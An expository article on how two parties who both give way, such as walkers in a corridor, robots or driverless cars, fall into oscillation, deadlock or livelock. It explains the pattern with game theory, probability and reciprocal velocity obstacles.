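# Oscillation and deadlock when people and AI agents each try to accommodate the other

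## How two parties who both give way can block each other

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again. Each is willing to make room, but both do so at once. Simulated robots and simulated driverless cars do this too. Something similar could in principle happen when an AI assistant tries to guess what its user wants while the user tries to fit in with the assistant.

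Different fields have their own names for parts of this pattern. Psychologists write about mutual hesitation, roboticists about a reciprocal dance, and programmers about deadlock and livelock. *Mutual-yielding failure* can serve as the umbrella term for cases where both parties make an accommodating move and, because both do, neither gets what either of them wanted. An *accommodating move* is a change of action to suit what one party expects the other to do or want.

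### The corridor and the doorway

Kish (2016), in *Oscillations in two-person avoidance control*, models the corridor case with two lanes. Alice and Bob walk towards each other in a hallway just wide enough for two, both on the window side. Each sees the other in the way and, after a short reaction delay, steps across to the wall side. That would work if the other person stayed put, but both move, so they are face to face again. After the same delay, each steps back to the window side. If their delays are identical, nothing in the model stops the alternation before they collide. Kish points out that either walker can end it at any time by stopping or communicating.

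In the doorway case, two people reach a door that only one can go through at a time, and neither moves. Each stops to let the other go first, sees the other standing still, assumes they are about to go, and keeps waiting. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes the same state for two artificial agents, each of which plans to stay where it is because it expects the other to move first. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a road example in which one driverless car is going straight over a junction and another is turning left across its path. Each car stops to let the other go, and both remain stopped.

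Alphonse and Gaston, two Frenchmen in an American comic strip that began in 1901, could never go anywhere because each insisted that the other go first. The software company Oracle uses them in its Java tutorials to explain deadlock. In its version, courtesy requires whoever bows to stay bowed until the friend returns the bow, so if both bow at the same instant, neither can straighten up. To explain livelock, Oracle puts them in a corridor and has them sidestep into each other's way.

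### Oscillation, deadlock, livelock and freezing

In a *deadlock*, such as the one at the doorway, each party waits for the other and neither moves. In a *livelock*, both stay active but make no progress. An *oscillation*, such as the one in the corridor, is a livelock in which both parties keep changing their actions in step, so the same conflict recurs in alternating form.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes oscillation from livelock in general by whether earlier states recur. Two storage machines that want the same shelf position, each backing off whenever it detects the other, are in livelock. They are also oscillating if they go back and forth between the same positions, but not if they keep moving to new ones.

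Computer science has a stricter set of conditions for deadlock, which Müller takes from a 1971 paper by Coffman and colleagues. Each task has exclusive use of some resource, it keeps what it holds while it waits for more, nobody can take that resource away, and the tasks wait for one another in a circle. Two people who each wait for the other to go through a doorway meet only the last condition. Neither holds what the other needs, so either could walk through at any moment, and their waiting depends entirely on what each expects. A nod can therefore end it, while a deadlocked program usually needs outside intervention. Cheng and colleagues test for deadlock by drawing an arrow from each car to the car it is waiting for. A deadlock exists when the arrows form a loop.

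Roboticists use "deadlock" more loosely. Their name for oscillation between two movers trying to pass each other is the *reciprocal dance*, which Johnson (2019) calls a sort of "oscillating deadlock" in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*. *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) applies "deadlock" to two simulated aircraft that keep reversing their headings without making progress. By the definitions above, both are oscillations, so "deadlock" in a robotics paper may refer to robots that are still moving.

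Freezing is different because it takes only one party. In the *freezing robot problem*, a robot ignores that people will make room, so every path looks unsafe and it stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the original definition, which also covers needless manoeuvres, and works through an example at a door wide enough for a robot and a pedestrian to pass together. A robot that predicts the pedestrian's path without allowing for its own effect on that path expects no space, so it dodges, although the pedestrian would probably have left some. Only the robot has misjudged, and the pedestrian walks through, whereas in a deadlock both would be stuck. A freeze can turn into a deadlock if the pedestrian politely stops to let the robot go.

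### When the failure can occur

Two parties who both give way block each other only if their aims are compatible, there is more than one outcome they would both accept, they choose their actions at about the same time, and neither reads or foresees the other's attempt to accommodate.

The two walkers in the corridor have compatible aims, since neither is trying to win. Passing on either side would suit them both, and having two workable options is part of the problem. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) survey in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* methods for robots in doorways, hallways and other tight spots. They note that two robots with the same incentives and the same information have several equivalent ways to avoid a collision, and can end up in deadlock or oscillation unless something determines which one they use. If Bob were pushing a trolley that fitted only along the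 wall, there would be one way to pass, and neither walker would have to guess which side the other would take.

Timing matters because a walker who has visibly moved gives the other something to react to. In Kish's model, if Alice reacts sufficiently faster than Bob, she is out of the way before he decides, and he walks straight on. In *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015) looked at real walkers who set off to one side and then had to switch. On average, about half a second separated the two walkers' sideways moves, and the researchers suggest that the first mover drew the other along. So "at about the same time" has to mean that each party commits itself before it has made proper use of what the other is doing, even if their feet don't move together.

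A party may fail to foresee the other's move by predicting it wrongly or by not predicting it at all. *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) describes pedestrians who wrongly predict which side the other will pass on. *NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on collision avoidance for robots, includes a simulation in which two agents want to swap places and each takes full responsibility for avoiding the other, as if the other would do nothing. Both swerve. The path now looks clear, so both turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again. They eventually get past each other, jerkily, so a mutual-yielding failure may delay the parties without blocking them permanently.

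Even when all the conditions hold, the two parties do not always block each other. For example, two walkers who each pick a side at random will pick compatible sides half the time.

### Three cases that look alike

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, give the example of two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road, swerve to the same side and crash. This is a mutual-yielding failure. If both drivers instead held their course because each wanted the other to give way, they would also crash, but their aims would conflict and neither would be accommodating the other. Game theorists call this situation chicken. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a test of social negotiation for language models, stages a version at a T-junction, where the model has to work out whether the other car is committed to driving through or ready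 to brake. More courtesy would help the two stubborn drivers, but the two who swerved were already courteous enough.

A robot can also stand still because of a fault in its own sensing or planning. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes how this can happen when a robot's map flickers between two interpretations, or when its controller replans every cycle with no rule that makes it commit. Each new plan rates doing nothing as slightly better than taking either of two near-equal routes, so the robot never sets off. A bystander might well think it was waiting for them, but if they leave, the robot still doesn't move, so the stop wasn't caused by anyone giving way. Cheng and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they built a deadlock detector for simulated cars. A stationary car is weak evidence of deadlock, so their detector draws an arrow between two cars only if one has stopped and the other's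 predicted path conflicts with the path the stopped car was about to take.

The robot that always yields is a harder case, because it does accommodate people. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) discuss cars whose makers program them to give way to pedestrians unconditionally. Pedestrians learn to assert priority every time, and the cars get stuck. Soni and Fox call this the freezing robot problem, extending the term from robots that misjudge people to robots that people have learned to exploit. This is not a mutual-yielding failure, because only the car yields and the pedestrian gets what they wanted.

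### Why the two parties need to differ

A *best response is* the action that works best given what one expects the other party to do. Bob's best response is to step to the wall if he expects Alice to stay by the window, and to stay where he is if he expects her to step to the wall. His expectation can in turn depend on what he thinks Alice expects him to do.

The *order of theory of mind* is the number of those layers in an agent's reasoning about the other's reasoning. Mu and colleagues define it step by step, and we can apply their definition to the corridor. An agent of order 0 treats the other as part of the surroundings, not as a reasoner, and, we suppose, walks straight on. An agent of order 1 assumes the other is of order 0, predicts that it will walk straight on, and steps aside. An agent of order 2 assumes the other is of order 1, predicts that it will step aside, and walks straight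 on.

Two agents of order 1 in the corridor both step aside, which is the mutual-yielding failure. Two agents of order 2 also clash, because each expects the other to move and walks on. An agent of order 1 and an agent of order 2 pass without trouble. Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best when their orders differ by exactly one, which means that deeper reasoning doesn't solve the problem if both agents do it equally.

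The parties need *symmetry breaking*, meaning anything that makes two similarly placed parties act differently. Chance can provide it. Kish has a version of the model in which each walker starts in a middle lane, picks left or right at random, and returns to the middle after a clash. The probability that the dance lasts for *n* rounds is then 0.5ⁿ, or one in eight for three rounds. Roles can also break the symmetry. For *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), laboratory members played shop clerk and customer in narrow aisles. When they turned their bodies to squeeze past, the person who owed the other priority usually turned first. On the rare occasions when both kept to the same side, one stopped and waited. Because this was role play among colleagues, it shows that such roles can settle who gives way, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in a real shop.

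A signal can also break the symmetry. It can be a word, a gesture, or *legible motion*, which is movement shaped so that an observer can tell early where the mover is going. Any method of breaking the symmetry has to affect the two parties differently. *Imagined Potential Games* reports a trick that frees one pair of agents from a deadlock, but warns that independent agents may all apply the same trick and end up in another deadlock.

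A *convention* is a shared rule, such as keeping right, that settles who does what before the parties meet. In control trials by Honma and colleagues, the experimenter told each walker beforehand which side to take, which is close to a perfect convention, and no walker set off to the wrong side. Everyday customs are weaker because people may forget them or come from places with different ones. Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Chandra and colleagues observe that a right-hand rule for robots can force a fast robot with low priority to brake suddenly.

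When a person and a machine interact repeatedly, each can also change its behaviour in response to the other, which is called *co-adaptation*. The result depends on the *adaptation rate*, the share of the needed correction that a party makes at each step. For example, two friends are walking together, one at 4 kilometres an hour and the other at 6. If each switches fully to the other's pace, they swap speeds and are still mismatched by the same amount. If each makes half the correction, both walk at 5.

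### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theoretical model shows that the failure follows from stated assumptions and which assumption to change to prevent it, but not how often those assumptions hold. For example, the assumption that both parties have the same reaction time is never exactly true of two people walking toward each other.

Experiments with two people capture real mutual adjustment, but the pairs rarely block each other. Sato and colleagues recruited 45 pairs of walkers and still saw too few hesitations to calibrate their measure of them. They ran extra trials in which displays told the walkers which way to go, half the time towards the same side. Clashes induced this way are useful for calibrating a measure but can't show how often clashes normally occur.

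When one side is a machine, researchers can hold its behaviour constant and vary one cue at a time, but the machine may not respond to the person at all. Sato and colleagues point out that the pre-programmed avatars in some earlier studies could not adapt to the person. Such studies can show how people interpret a turned head or a shifted shoulder, but they cannot reproduce a failure that depends on both sides reacting.

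Researchers can repeat tests between machines and use them to search for failures. Cheng and colleagues do this by steering simulated cars towards the same spot at the same moment. A high number of deadlocks in such a search shows that the driving software can get stuck and in what circumstances, but not how often cars would get stuck in ordinary traffic.

Observing robots and cars in public reveals real incidents and their consequences, but usually not what each party intended. A video of two cars stopped at a junction could show mutual courtesy, mutual stubbornness or a sensor fault. Telling these apart requires the vehicles' own logs or a good reconstruction of what each car was about to do.

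## Why two sensible responses can clash

### The corridor as a game

Viewed from above, Alice and Bob's hallway has a "window side" and a "wall side", labels that mean the same thing to both of them. In each round, they pick a side at the same moment. Mu and colleagues use a game with this structure, in which both players get nothing if they choose the same option and 5 points each if they choose different ones. Alice's points come first in each cell.

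| | Bob by the window | Bob by the wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice by the window** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| **Alice by the wall** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four combinations let them pass, one with Alice by the window and Bob by the wall, and the other with their positions reversed. Each is what game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither person can gain by moving alone. Both equilibria have the same payoffs, so Alice and Bob don't disagree about which one they want. But neither can tell from the payoffs which side the other will take.

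Now suppose they have just clashed by the window. Each has seen where the other stood and has to choose again. If each expects the other to stay, both cross to the wall and clash there. If they keep expecting this, they keep crossing back and forth together, which is oscillation. If instead each expects the other to cross, both stay by the window for as long as that expectation lasts, which is deadlock.

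If Alice expects Bob to stay and Bob expects Alice to cross, she crosses, he stays, and they pass at once. Their expectations differ, so both turn out to be right. They haven't reasoned any better than the other two pairs, since everyone in all three cases makes the best response to what they expect.

### Thinking one step further

These expectations match the orders of theory of mind. After a clash, an agent of order 0 takes the other's position as fixed and crosses. An agent of order 1 expects that and stays, and an agent of order 2 expects its partner to stay and crosses. (The actions are the reverse of those in the earlier example, where the walkers had not yet clashed, but the pattern is the same.)

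| | Bob: order 0, crosses | Bob: order 1, stays | Bob: order 2, crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: order 0, crosses** | oscillation | they pass | oscillation |
| **Alice: order 1, stays** | they pass | deadlock | they pass |
| **Alice: order 2, crosses** | oscillation | they pass | oscillation |

For orders 0 to 2, a pair fails when both orders are even or both are odd. Mu and colleagues had language models play the game and found the same pattern when the models could see only the previous round.

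If Alice and Bob are both of order 0 and get tired of dodging, they might each think one step further and move up to order 1. Both then stay put, and the oscillation becomes a deadlock. If each thinks one more step ahead, the oscillation returns.

Mu and colleagues stop at order 2 because earlier research suggests that people rarely go deeper. In theory the pattern continues, since each order does the opposite of the one below it. An agent of order 3 would stay, and so get past an agent of order 0, despite mistaking it for a much deeper thinker. A smooth pass is therefore poor evidence that either party understood the other.

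### Why goodwill is not enough

In the corridor, the two parties want the same thing. We can use a game with a conflict of interest to check whether clashes in other settings come from selfishness, and whether people who cared more about each other would avoid them.

Alice wants to go to a concert and Bob wants to see a film, but each would rather be with the other than alone. They can't reach each other and must set out separately. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. The middle column below shows each person's own enjoyment, with Alice's first. The last column shows what each maximises if they care only about the other's enjoyment.

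| Outcome | Each cares about themselves | Each cares only about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the concert | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Both at the film | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| In different places | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last column is the same game with the preferences swapped. Alice now favours the film for Bob's sake, and Bob favours the concert for hers. If both are generous and head for the other's favourite, they miss each other, just as they would if both were selfish and headed for their own.

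A moderate amount of generosity doesn't solve it either. Let *w* be the weight that each puts on the other's enjoyment, and 1 − *w* the weight on their own. The concert together is then worth 3(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 3 − *w* to Alice, and the film together is worth 2 + *w*. For every *w* from 0 to 1, both values are above the zero she gets if they miss each other, so both outings remain equilibria. At *w* = ½, the two outings are worth the same to her, and to Bob as well. They no longer disagree, but they still have to guess where to meet, much as they had to guess sides in the corridor.

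Generosity can even make the outcome worse when two people miss each other. Suppose attending your own favourite event alone is worth 1 and attending the other person's alone is worth 0. If Alice and Bob are both selfish, they get 1 each, but if they are both generous, they get 0 each, because Alice is at Bob's film while Bob is at Alice's concert.

Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, considers spouses who divide a fixed amount between them. He uses the economist Gary Becker's term "excessive altruism" for couples who disagree because each wants to take the smaller share. His literary example is O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi", in which a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Pollak thinks the case has limited practical importance, and for household budgets he is probably right. But ordinary manners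 are enough to make two strangers at a doorway keep giving way to each other for a few seconds, even if neither cares more about the other than about themselves.

Goodwill can also do harm when no guessing is involved. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism often makes people exploitable and can leave everyone in a family worse off. In their account, an altruist may do something undesirable now to discourage exploitation later. For example, a man who can never refuse his brother a loan might tie up his savings in something he doesn't much want. Altruists also find agreements hard to enforce, because they hate to punish a betrayal. The outing game is different because the two people end up in different places even though neither exploits the other.

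### Why identical agents stay tied

Suppose we replace Alice and Bob with two robots that can't communicate and that run the same deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input. After a clash by the window, each robot detects that they are both by the window. Since they have the same input, they either both cross or both stay. Either way they are on the same side again with the same history, so they will clash in every later round too, however clever the program is.

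The argument holds only if the two inputs don't differ in any relevant way. Robots meeting in a hallway do differ, because they face opposite ways. The rule "go to your own right" therefore sends them to opposite sides, whereas "go to the window side" sends both to the same side. Keeping right works even between identical robots because the side each one takes depends on the way it faces.

A right-of-way rule can fail to settle who goes first. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates driverless cars that follow Japanese right-of-way rules, under which a car gives way to one on its left. When three cars meet at a crossroads, one has no car on its left and can go. When four meet, every car has another on its left, so under this rule they must all give way. A further rule favours a car that is clearly closer to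 the junction, by more than two metres in the simulation. If all four are about equally close, that rule doesn't help either, and all four may wait. The paper cites a result from the theory of concurrent systems that deterministic choices alone cannot rule out such a deadlock.

Waiting and then trying again doesn't help if both parties wait equally long. Suppose two robots stop at a doorway, each programmed to go after three seconds without movement. Both set off at the same time, block each other, and back away, and their timers restart together. If this keeps happening, the deadlock turns into a livelock, in which both robots keep moving but neither gets through.

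### Leaving it to chance

Chance can separate two parties that nothing else separates. Suppose that after each clash Alice and Bob each switch sides with probability *p*, independently of one another. The clash ends if exactly one of them switches. The probability that Alice switches and Bob stays is *p*(1 − *p*), and the probability of the reverse is the same, so a clash ends in any given round with probability

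2*p*(1 − *p*).

If both use the same *p*, the chance of ending the clash in a given round is highest when *p* is one half. That chance is then also one half, so the clash lasts two rounds on average.

If each switches with probability *p* = 0.9, the probability of getting past in a round falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the average rises to about 5.6 rounds. After five rounds, 37 per cent of these pairs would still be blocked, against about 3 per cent of pairs who switch half the time. With *p* = 0.1 the probability of getting past is also 0.18, but the pair mostly stand facing each other instead of dodging back and forth.

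If Alice switches with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, the formula becomes *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Setting *q* to one half makes the answer one half whatever *p* is. Bob can therefore secure an even chance in every round by tossing a fair coin, even if he knows nothing about Alice's habits. If he knows that she switches nine times out of ten, he can do better by staying where he is.

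The best probability of moving is lower when there are more parties. In the simulation by Pruekprasert and colleagues, a car that has detected a deadlock may pull away with probability 0.25 instead of following its usual calculation. If four stopped cars all did this at once, exactly one would move 42 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible when all four use the same probability. With a probability of one half, exactly one would move only 25 per cent of the time, because two or more would often set off together.

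Random waiting times also work if they vary enough. Suppose each robot at the doorway waits for a random time between zero and *T* seconds and needs *r* seconds to notice that the other has started. They clash again if their waiting times differ by less than *r*, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *r*/*T*)². With a reaction time of half a second and waits of up to one second, the probability is 75 per cent. Waits of up to four seconds reduce it to 23 per cent, but they also increase the average time before the first robot moves from a third of a second to 1.3 seconds.

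### Whether they can learn to coordinate

Learning theory provides less assurance than one might hope that two people who keep blocking each other will learn to stop, even though Alice ought to stop expecting Bob to cross once he has stayed by the window ten times in a row.

*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes two players who choose incompatible actions forever, each always expecting the other to switch in the next round. Nothing either player has observed contradicts this expectation, because past rounds never strictly rule out a change in the next one. It is also not unreasonable to expect a change, since each player knows that the other is learning too.

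One reply is that a sensible player starts with some belief about how the other behaves and updates it by the rules of probability. Goyal and Janssen discuss a result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Roughly, such a player will eventually predict the other correctly if the player's starting beliefs gave some weight, however small, to what the other is actually doing. Goyal and Janssen object that there are far more possible strategies than anyone's starting beliefs can cover. Players who happen to have suitable beliefs must already share some idea of which behaviour is normal.

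In the corridor, for example, Alice is certain that Bob will eventually cross, and in each round she puts the chance that he does at two in three. She never revises that figure, however long he stays, so she never moves. If she instead starts with a 1 per cent chance that Bob will never cross, she considers this more likely each time he stays. After he has stayed four times, she puts the chance that he will stay again above one half, and she crosses.

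That works if Bob really never moves. But if he started with the same beliefs about Alice as she had about him, he has also watched her stay four times, and he crosses in the same round as she does. They have both learned, but they still act alike, so the argument about identical robots also applies to identical learners.

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, look for the best strategy for two players who have the same preferences and face the same choice repeatedly. Goyal and Janssen explain that, with two options, the players should choose at random with equal probability until their choices fit, then use that success to coordinate from then on. With three options, the players can do better. Suppose two friends want to have lunch together at one of three cafés. They cannot contact each other and have no shared names for the cafés, but each finds out afterwards where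 the other went. On the first day, each picks a café at random. If they miss each other, they both go to the one café that neither has visited on the second day.

This works even though the friends follow identical instructions, because their first miss leaves one café that neither of them chose. With only two cafés, a miss means they have chosen both. They will miss again if they both stay with their choices or both swap, so they have to rely on chance again. The corridor presents the same problem because it has only two sides.

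In examples that Haller and Crawford analyse, players also use past success as a guide, treating it as a reason to expect the same again. Early on, some even choose an action with a lower payoff than another, whatever the partner does, hoping to set a precedent that both can use later.

Goyal and Janssen object that a precedent can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose two colleagues, Alice and Bob, reach the same office door together every morning, and on Monday Bob let Alice go first. On Tuesday they could repeat what worked or take turns, and these policies are equally good if both people follow the same one. But if Bob thinks Alice goes first again and Alice thinks it is Bob's turn, they get stuck waiting for each other, even though both are thoughtful and remember Monday.

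Two people can clash even when both want what is best for the pair. Goyal and Janssen consider players who each work out the best plan for the pair and then do their own part in it. This works when there is a single best plan, but when there are several, each player may follow a different one. Goyal and Janssen conclude that people need to share some convention before they can reason their way to another. They accept that people generally coordinate very well in real life, but they attribute this to something shared, not to each person's reasoning alone.

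### Focal points and conventions

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described *focal points*, which are options that both parties find conspicuous and that each expects the other to find conspicuous. A focal point need not be better than the alternatives. If Alice and Bob have lost each other in a park with one fountain and forty benches, they will probably both try the fountain, even though a bench would be more comfortable.

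In the corridor, a useful focal point has to specify a combination of positions, not just one place. If both walkers are drawn to the window side by its fine view, they clash. "Each keeps to their own right" can work because it specifies where both of them go.

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis gave a related account of *convention*. Roughly, a convention is a regular way of behaving that people follow because they expect others to, and that suits them as long as others do. Driving on the right is the standard example. A whole country could drive on the left just as well, but nobody gains by switching alone.

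Goyal and Janssen mention the everyday coordination problem of a telephone call that is cut off, which has the same structure as the corridor. If both people ring back, they may each get an engaged tone, and if both wait, neither gets a call. They need to do different things, so the payoff table above applies, with "ring" and "wait" in place of the two sides. A convention that the original caller rings back would settle it, because the two people already had different roles.

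Goyal and Janssen take up the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's argument that a precedent doesn't by itself give a rational person a reason to conform. Alice and Bob each have reason to keep right only if the other will, so reasoning about the game alone can't tell either of them what to do. In practice, habit, upbringing and the law make it likely that Bob will keep right whether or not he has thought about Alice, and that gives her enough reason to do the same.

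### What real encounters add

In the game, both parties choose at the same moment, neither can signal, and both have the same role. Most meetings between people break at least one of these assumptions, which is largely why people usually pass each other in corridors without trouble.

A walker who visibly moves first saves the other from having to guess, as in Kish's model, but only if the move is hard to reverse or at least looks that way. If Bob thinks Alice might step back at any moment, he still has to guess what she will do.

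Signals can clash just like steps. Two people at a doorway might both say "after you", for example. Goyal and Janssen note that some philosophers regard communication as a coordination problem, since both sides have to attach the same meaning to the same sign. If Alice says "I'll go right", that doesn't help Bob much unless he can tell whether she means her right or his.

Unequal roles put otherwise simultaneous choices in order. In a simulation by Pruekprasert and colleagues, each car ranks all the cars at the junction by priority and works out everyone's best action in that order. The top-ranked car gives less weight to keeping its distance unless a collision is close, so that the cars don't all hold back at once. Their actions can still clash if two cars have different rankings, so a car that follows the law compares its predictions with what the others actually do and looks for a ranking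 that fits better. It adopts the new ranking immediately if that means accelerating less, but only with probability 0.25 if that means accelerating more, because wrongly accelerating more could end in a crash.

The game also allows each walker only two positions, one side or the other. People and robots can correct partway, see what happens, and then correct further, so the outcome depends on how large each correction is and how late it comes.

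## How delay and overcorrection produce oscillation and freezing

### When two corrections add up to too much

Take again the two friends who are walking together, one at 4 kilometres an hour and the other at 6. The gap between them, *d*, is 2 kilometres an hour. At each step one friend makes up a share *a* of the gap and the other makes up a share *b*, both at the same moment, so the gap becomes

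(1 − *a* − *b*)*d*.

When each friend switches fully to the other's pace, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the gap becomes −*d*, so they keep swapping speeds for as long as they follow the same rule. The gap closes in one step if each friend corrects half of it, or if one corrects all of it while the other keeps a steady pace.

The outcome depends only on the sum of the two shares. A minus sign in the table means the friend who was slower is now faster.

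| *a* + *b* | Example | Gap after steps 1, 2 and 3 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a quarter each | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 1 | half each, or all and nothing | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | all and half | −1, 0.5, −0.25 |
| 2 | all each | −2, 2, −2 |
| 2.5 | one and a quarter each | −3, 4.5, −6.75 |

This is only an illustration, since real walkers adapt at different rates. But the difficulty it isolates is real, because each party controls only its own correction while the outcome depends on the sum of both. A full correction, which would be ideal if the other party did nothing, is useless if both parties make one.

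### Reacting late

Suppose each friend makes half the correction but responds to the gap as it was one step earlier. Both first move to 5 kilometres an hour, so their speeds match. At the next step, each is still responding to the old gap, so the slower friend speeds up to 6 and the faster one slows to 4. They hold those speeds for a step because they are responding to the moment when they matched. Then they return through 5 to their starting speeds in two steps, and the cycle repeats.

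With this delay, the friends never settle if each makes half the correction, although that worked perfectly with fresh information. The oscillation now stops dying away when their shares add up to 1, rather than 2. Corrections therefore need to be smaller when information is late. If each friend makes only a quarter of the correction, they overshoot by half a kilometre an hour and then settle.

The walkers in Kish's corridor can only change lanes or stay put, so they can't make small corrections. Kish gives two conditions for oscillation. The walkers must first dodge in the same direction, and the delays must reverse the phase of their positions at the oscillation frequency, which roughly means that each response comes half a cycle late. Crossing to the wall and back takes two reaction delays, so each walker leaves a lane just as the other does.

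These walkers would clash even without a delay. Kish points out that if they responded instantly, they would switch lanes infinitely fast. The delay determines how fast they switch, and a difference between their delays lets them escape.

We can use the model to calculate how large that difference has to be. At the end of each delay, a walker averages the sideways distance between the two since the last check, and changes lanes if the average is too small. In Kish's simulations, the threshold is a quarter of the distance between the lanes, and Bob's delay is 100 units of time. If Alice's delay is 75, she has been out of the way long enough when Bob decides, and he walks straight on. By Kish's formula, Bob follows her into the other lane twice before they get past each other if her delay is 90, and 24 times if it is 99. Two people with delays that similar would bump into each other long before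 the difference let them pass.

### Robots that each do the whole job

Robot designers met the problem of overcorrection when they took a method meant for dodging passive objects and gave it to every robot in the room. The method uses *velocity obstacles*, which Fiorini and Shiller introduced in 1998. The velocity obstacle of an object B, for a robot A, is the set of all velocities that would make A hit B at some point if B kept its present velocity. If both are discs with positions *p*, radii *r* and velocities *v*, a velocity *v* for A belongs to the set when, at some future time *t*,

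|*t*(*v* − *v*<sub>B</sub>) − (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)| < *r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is the distance between their centres at time *t*, so the condition means that the discs overlap. In each planning cycle, the robot considers only velocities outside the set and picks the one that takes it most directly towards its goal.

Suppose two robots, each a metre wide, are 10 metres apart and heading straight for each other, each at 1 metre per second. Their centres need to be a metre apart sideways when they meet in five seconds, so they have to drift apart at about 0.2 metres per second. Each robot is programmed to treat the other as holding its course, so each supplies the whole 0.2 itself, and they drift apart at 0.4, twice what they need. In the next cycle, each detects that the other's drift is enough on its own and returns to its straight course, which puts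 them back on a collision course. This is the case where both *a* and *b* are 1, and the same thing happened to the two agents in *NH-TTC* that each took full responsibility.

Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, prove that once both robots have swerved, their old velocities always become safe choices again. They also point out that the robots oscillate even if they agree from the start on which side to pass. They therefore reserve the term "reciprocal dance" for robots that have not agreed on a side.

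Van den Berg and colleagues discuss an earlier method in which each robot predicts the other's reaction. The first robot's choice depends on what it expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and so on to some fixed depth. The chosen velocities can flip between odd and even depths without converging. The same alternation appeared with orders of theory of mind in the corridor.

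Their own solution is to have each robot do half. A robot's new velocity is the average of its current velocity and one that lies outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot now drifts at 0.1 metres per second, which adds up to the 0.2 they need. In the next cycle, each robot detects that the other is drifting at 0.1. Going straight again would leave them short, so the old course is still ruled out and both keep the new one. The set of velocities that this rule forbids is the *reciprocal velocity obstacle*, written

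{*v*′ : 2*v*′ − *v*<sub>A</sub> lies in the velocity obstacle}.

The shares can be unequal. A heavily loaded robot could take a fifth of the correction and a nimble one four-fifths, and the guarantees would still hold, as long as the shares add up to 1 and both robots know which share is theirs.

### Agreeing on a side

Halving the correction doesn't help two robots that dodge to the same side. They are still face to face whether both shift 10 centimetres towards the window or both shift a metre. The shares in the gap model add up only if the two parties move in opposite directions.

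Van den Berg and colleagues show that their robots automatically choose compatible sides if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues (2011), in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, explain why this often fails in practice. To make progress, a robot usually has to pick the permitted velocity closest to the one that points at its goal, and that choice may put it on the other side. A third robot may also block the closest option. Two robots can then choose incompatible sides and, in extreme cases, keep dodging forever.

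Snape and colleagues remove most of these clashes by requiring a larger correction for passing on one side than on the other. The robots' current velocities already favor one side slightly, and the geometry ensures that both robots calculate the same side. A robot that passes on that side makes half of the correction. It has to make the full correction to pass on the other side, so it is less likely to choose that side. When the velocities favor neither side, the program defaults to each robot's own left, which works for the same reason as keeping right.

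In a test of the hybrid rule, five small wheeled robots started around a circle and each drove to the opposite point, so that all five met in the middle. With ordinary velocity obstacles, the robots oscillated and their tracks were jagged. When each robot took a half share of the avoidance, the tracks were jagged only at the beginning, while the robots were still dodging to incompatible sides. With the hybrid rule, the tracks were smooth throughout. The test was small, and sensing was good because an overhead camera located every robot to within a centimetre. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) proposed that uncertain sensing can itself cause reciprocal dances, which is plausible because two robots with slightly wrong measurements may choose incompatible sides.

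A single robot can overcorrect on its own. When a robot in Snape and colleagues' system tried to finish a turn in less than one control cycle, it turned too far before it could stop, and wobbled. They therefore had each robot aim to complete its turn over three cycles, another way of making smaller corrections when information arrives late.

### What happens when the other party is a person

A person facing a robot hasn't agreed to make half of the correction. Suppose that a pedestrian coming towards a half-share robot is looking at a phone and makes none of it. The distances and speeds are the same as before, and the robot replans once a second. It starts by drifting at 0.1 metres per second, then adds half of the correction still needed each time it replans. When they meet, it is 3 centimetres short of the clearance it needs. If it replans twice a second, it is only about a millimetre short.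 A half-share robot can therefore cope with someone who does nothing, if it sees them early and replans often.

A robot that takes half the responsibility for avoiding a pedestrian does much worse if it notices them late. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a pillar 2 metres away and the robot replans twice a second, it ends up 25 centimetres short of clearing them. A robot that took full responsibility, and could move sideways fast enough, would just get past. This is why robots usually follow one rule for other robots and another for things that can't react. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023), for example, calls the half share unsuitable for avoiding an obstacle. Snape and colleagues likewise gave full responsibility to robots that had to cross the path of one moving at constant velocity. But they told the robots which one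 it was, and left open how a robot could work that out for itself. A pedestrian may also start to react halfway through the encounter, when they look up.

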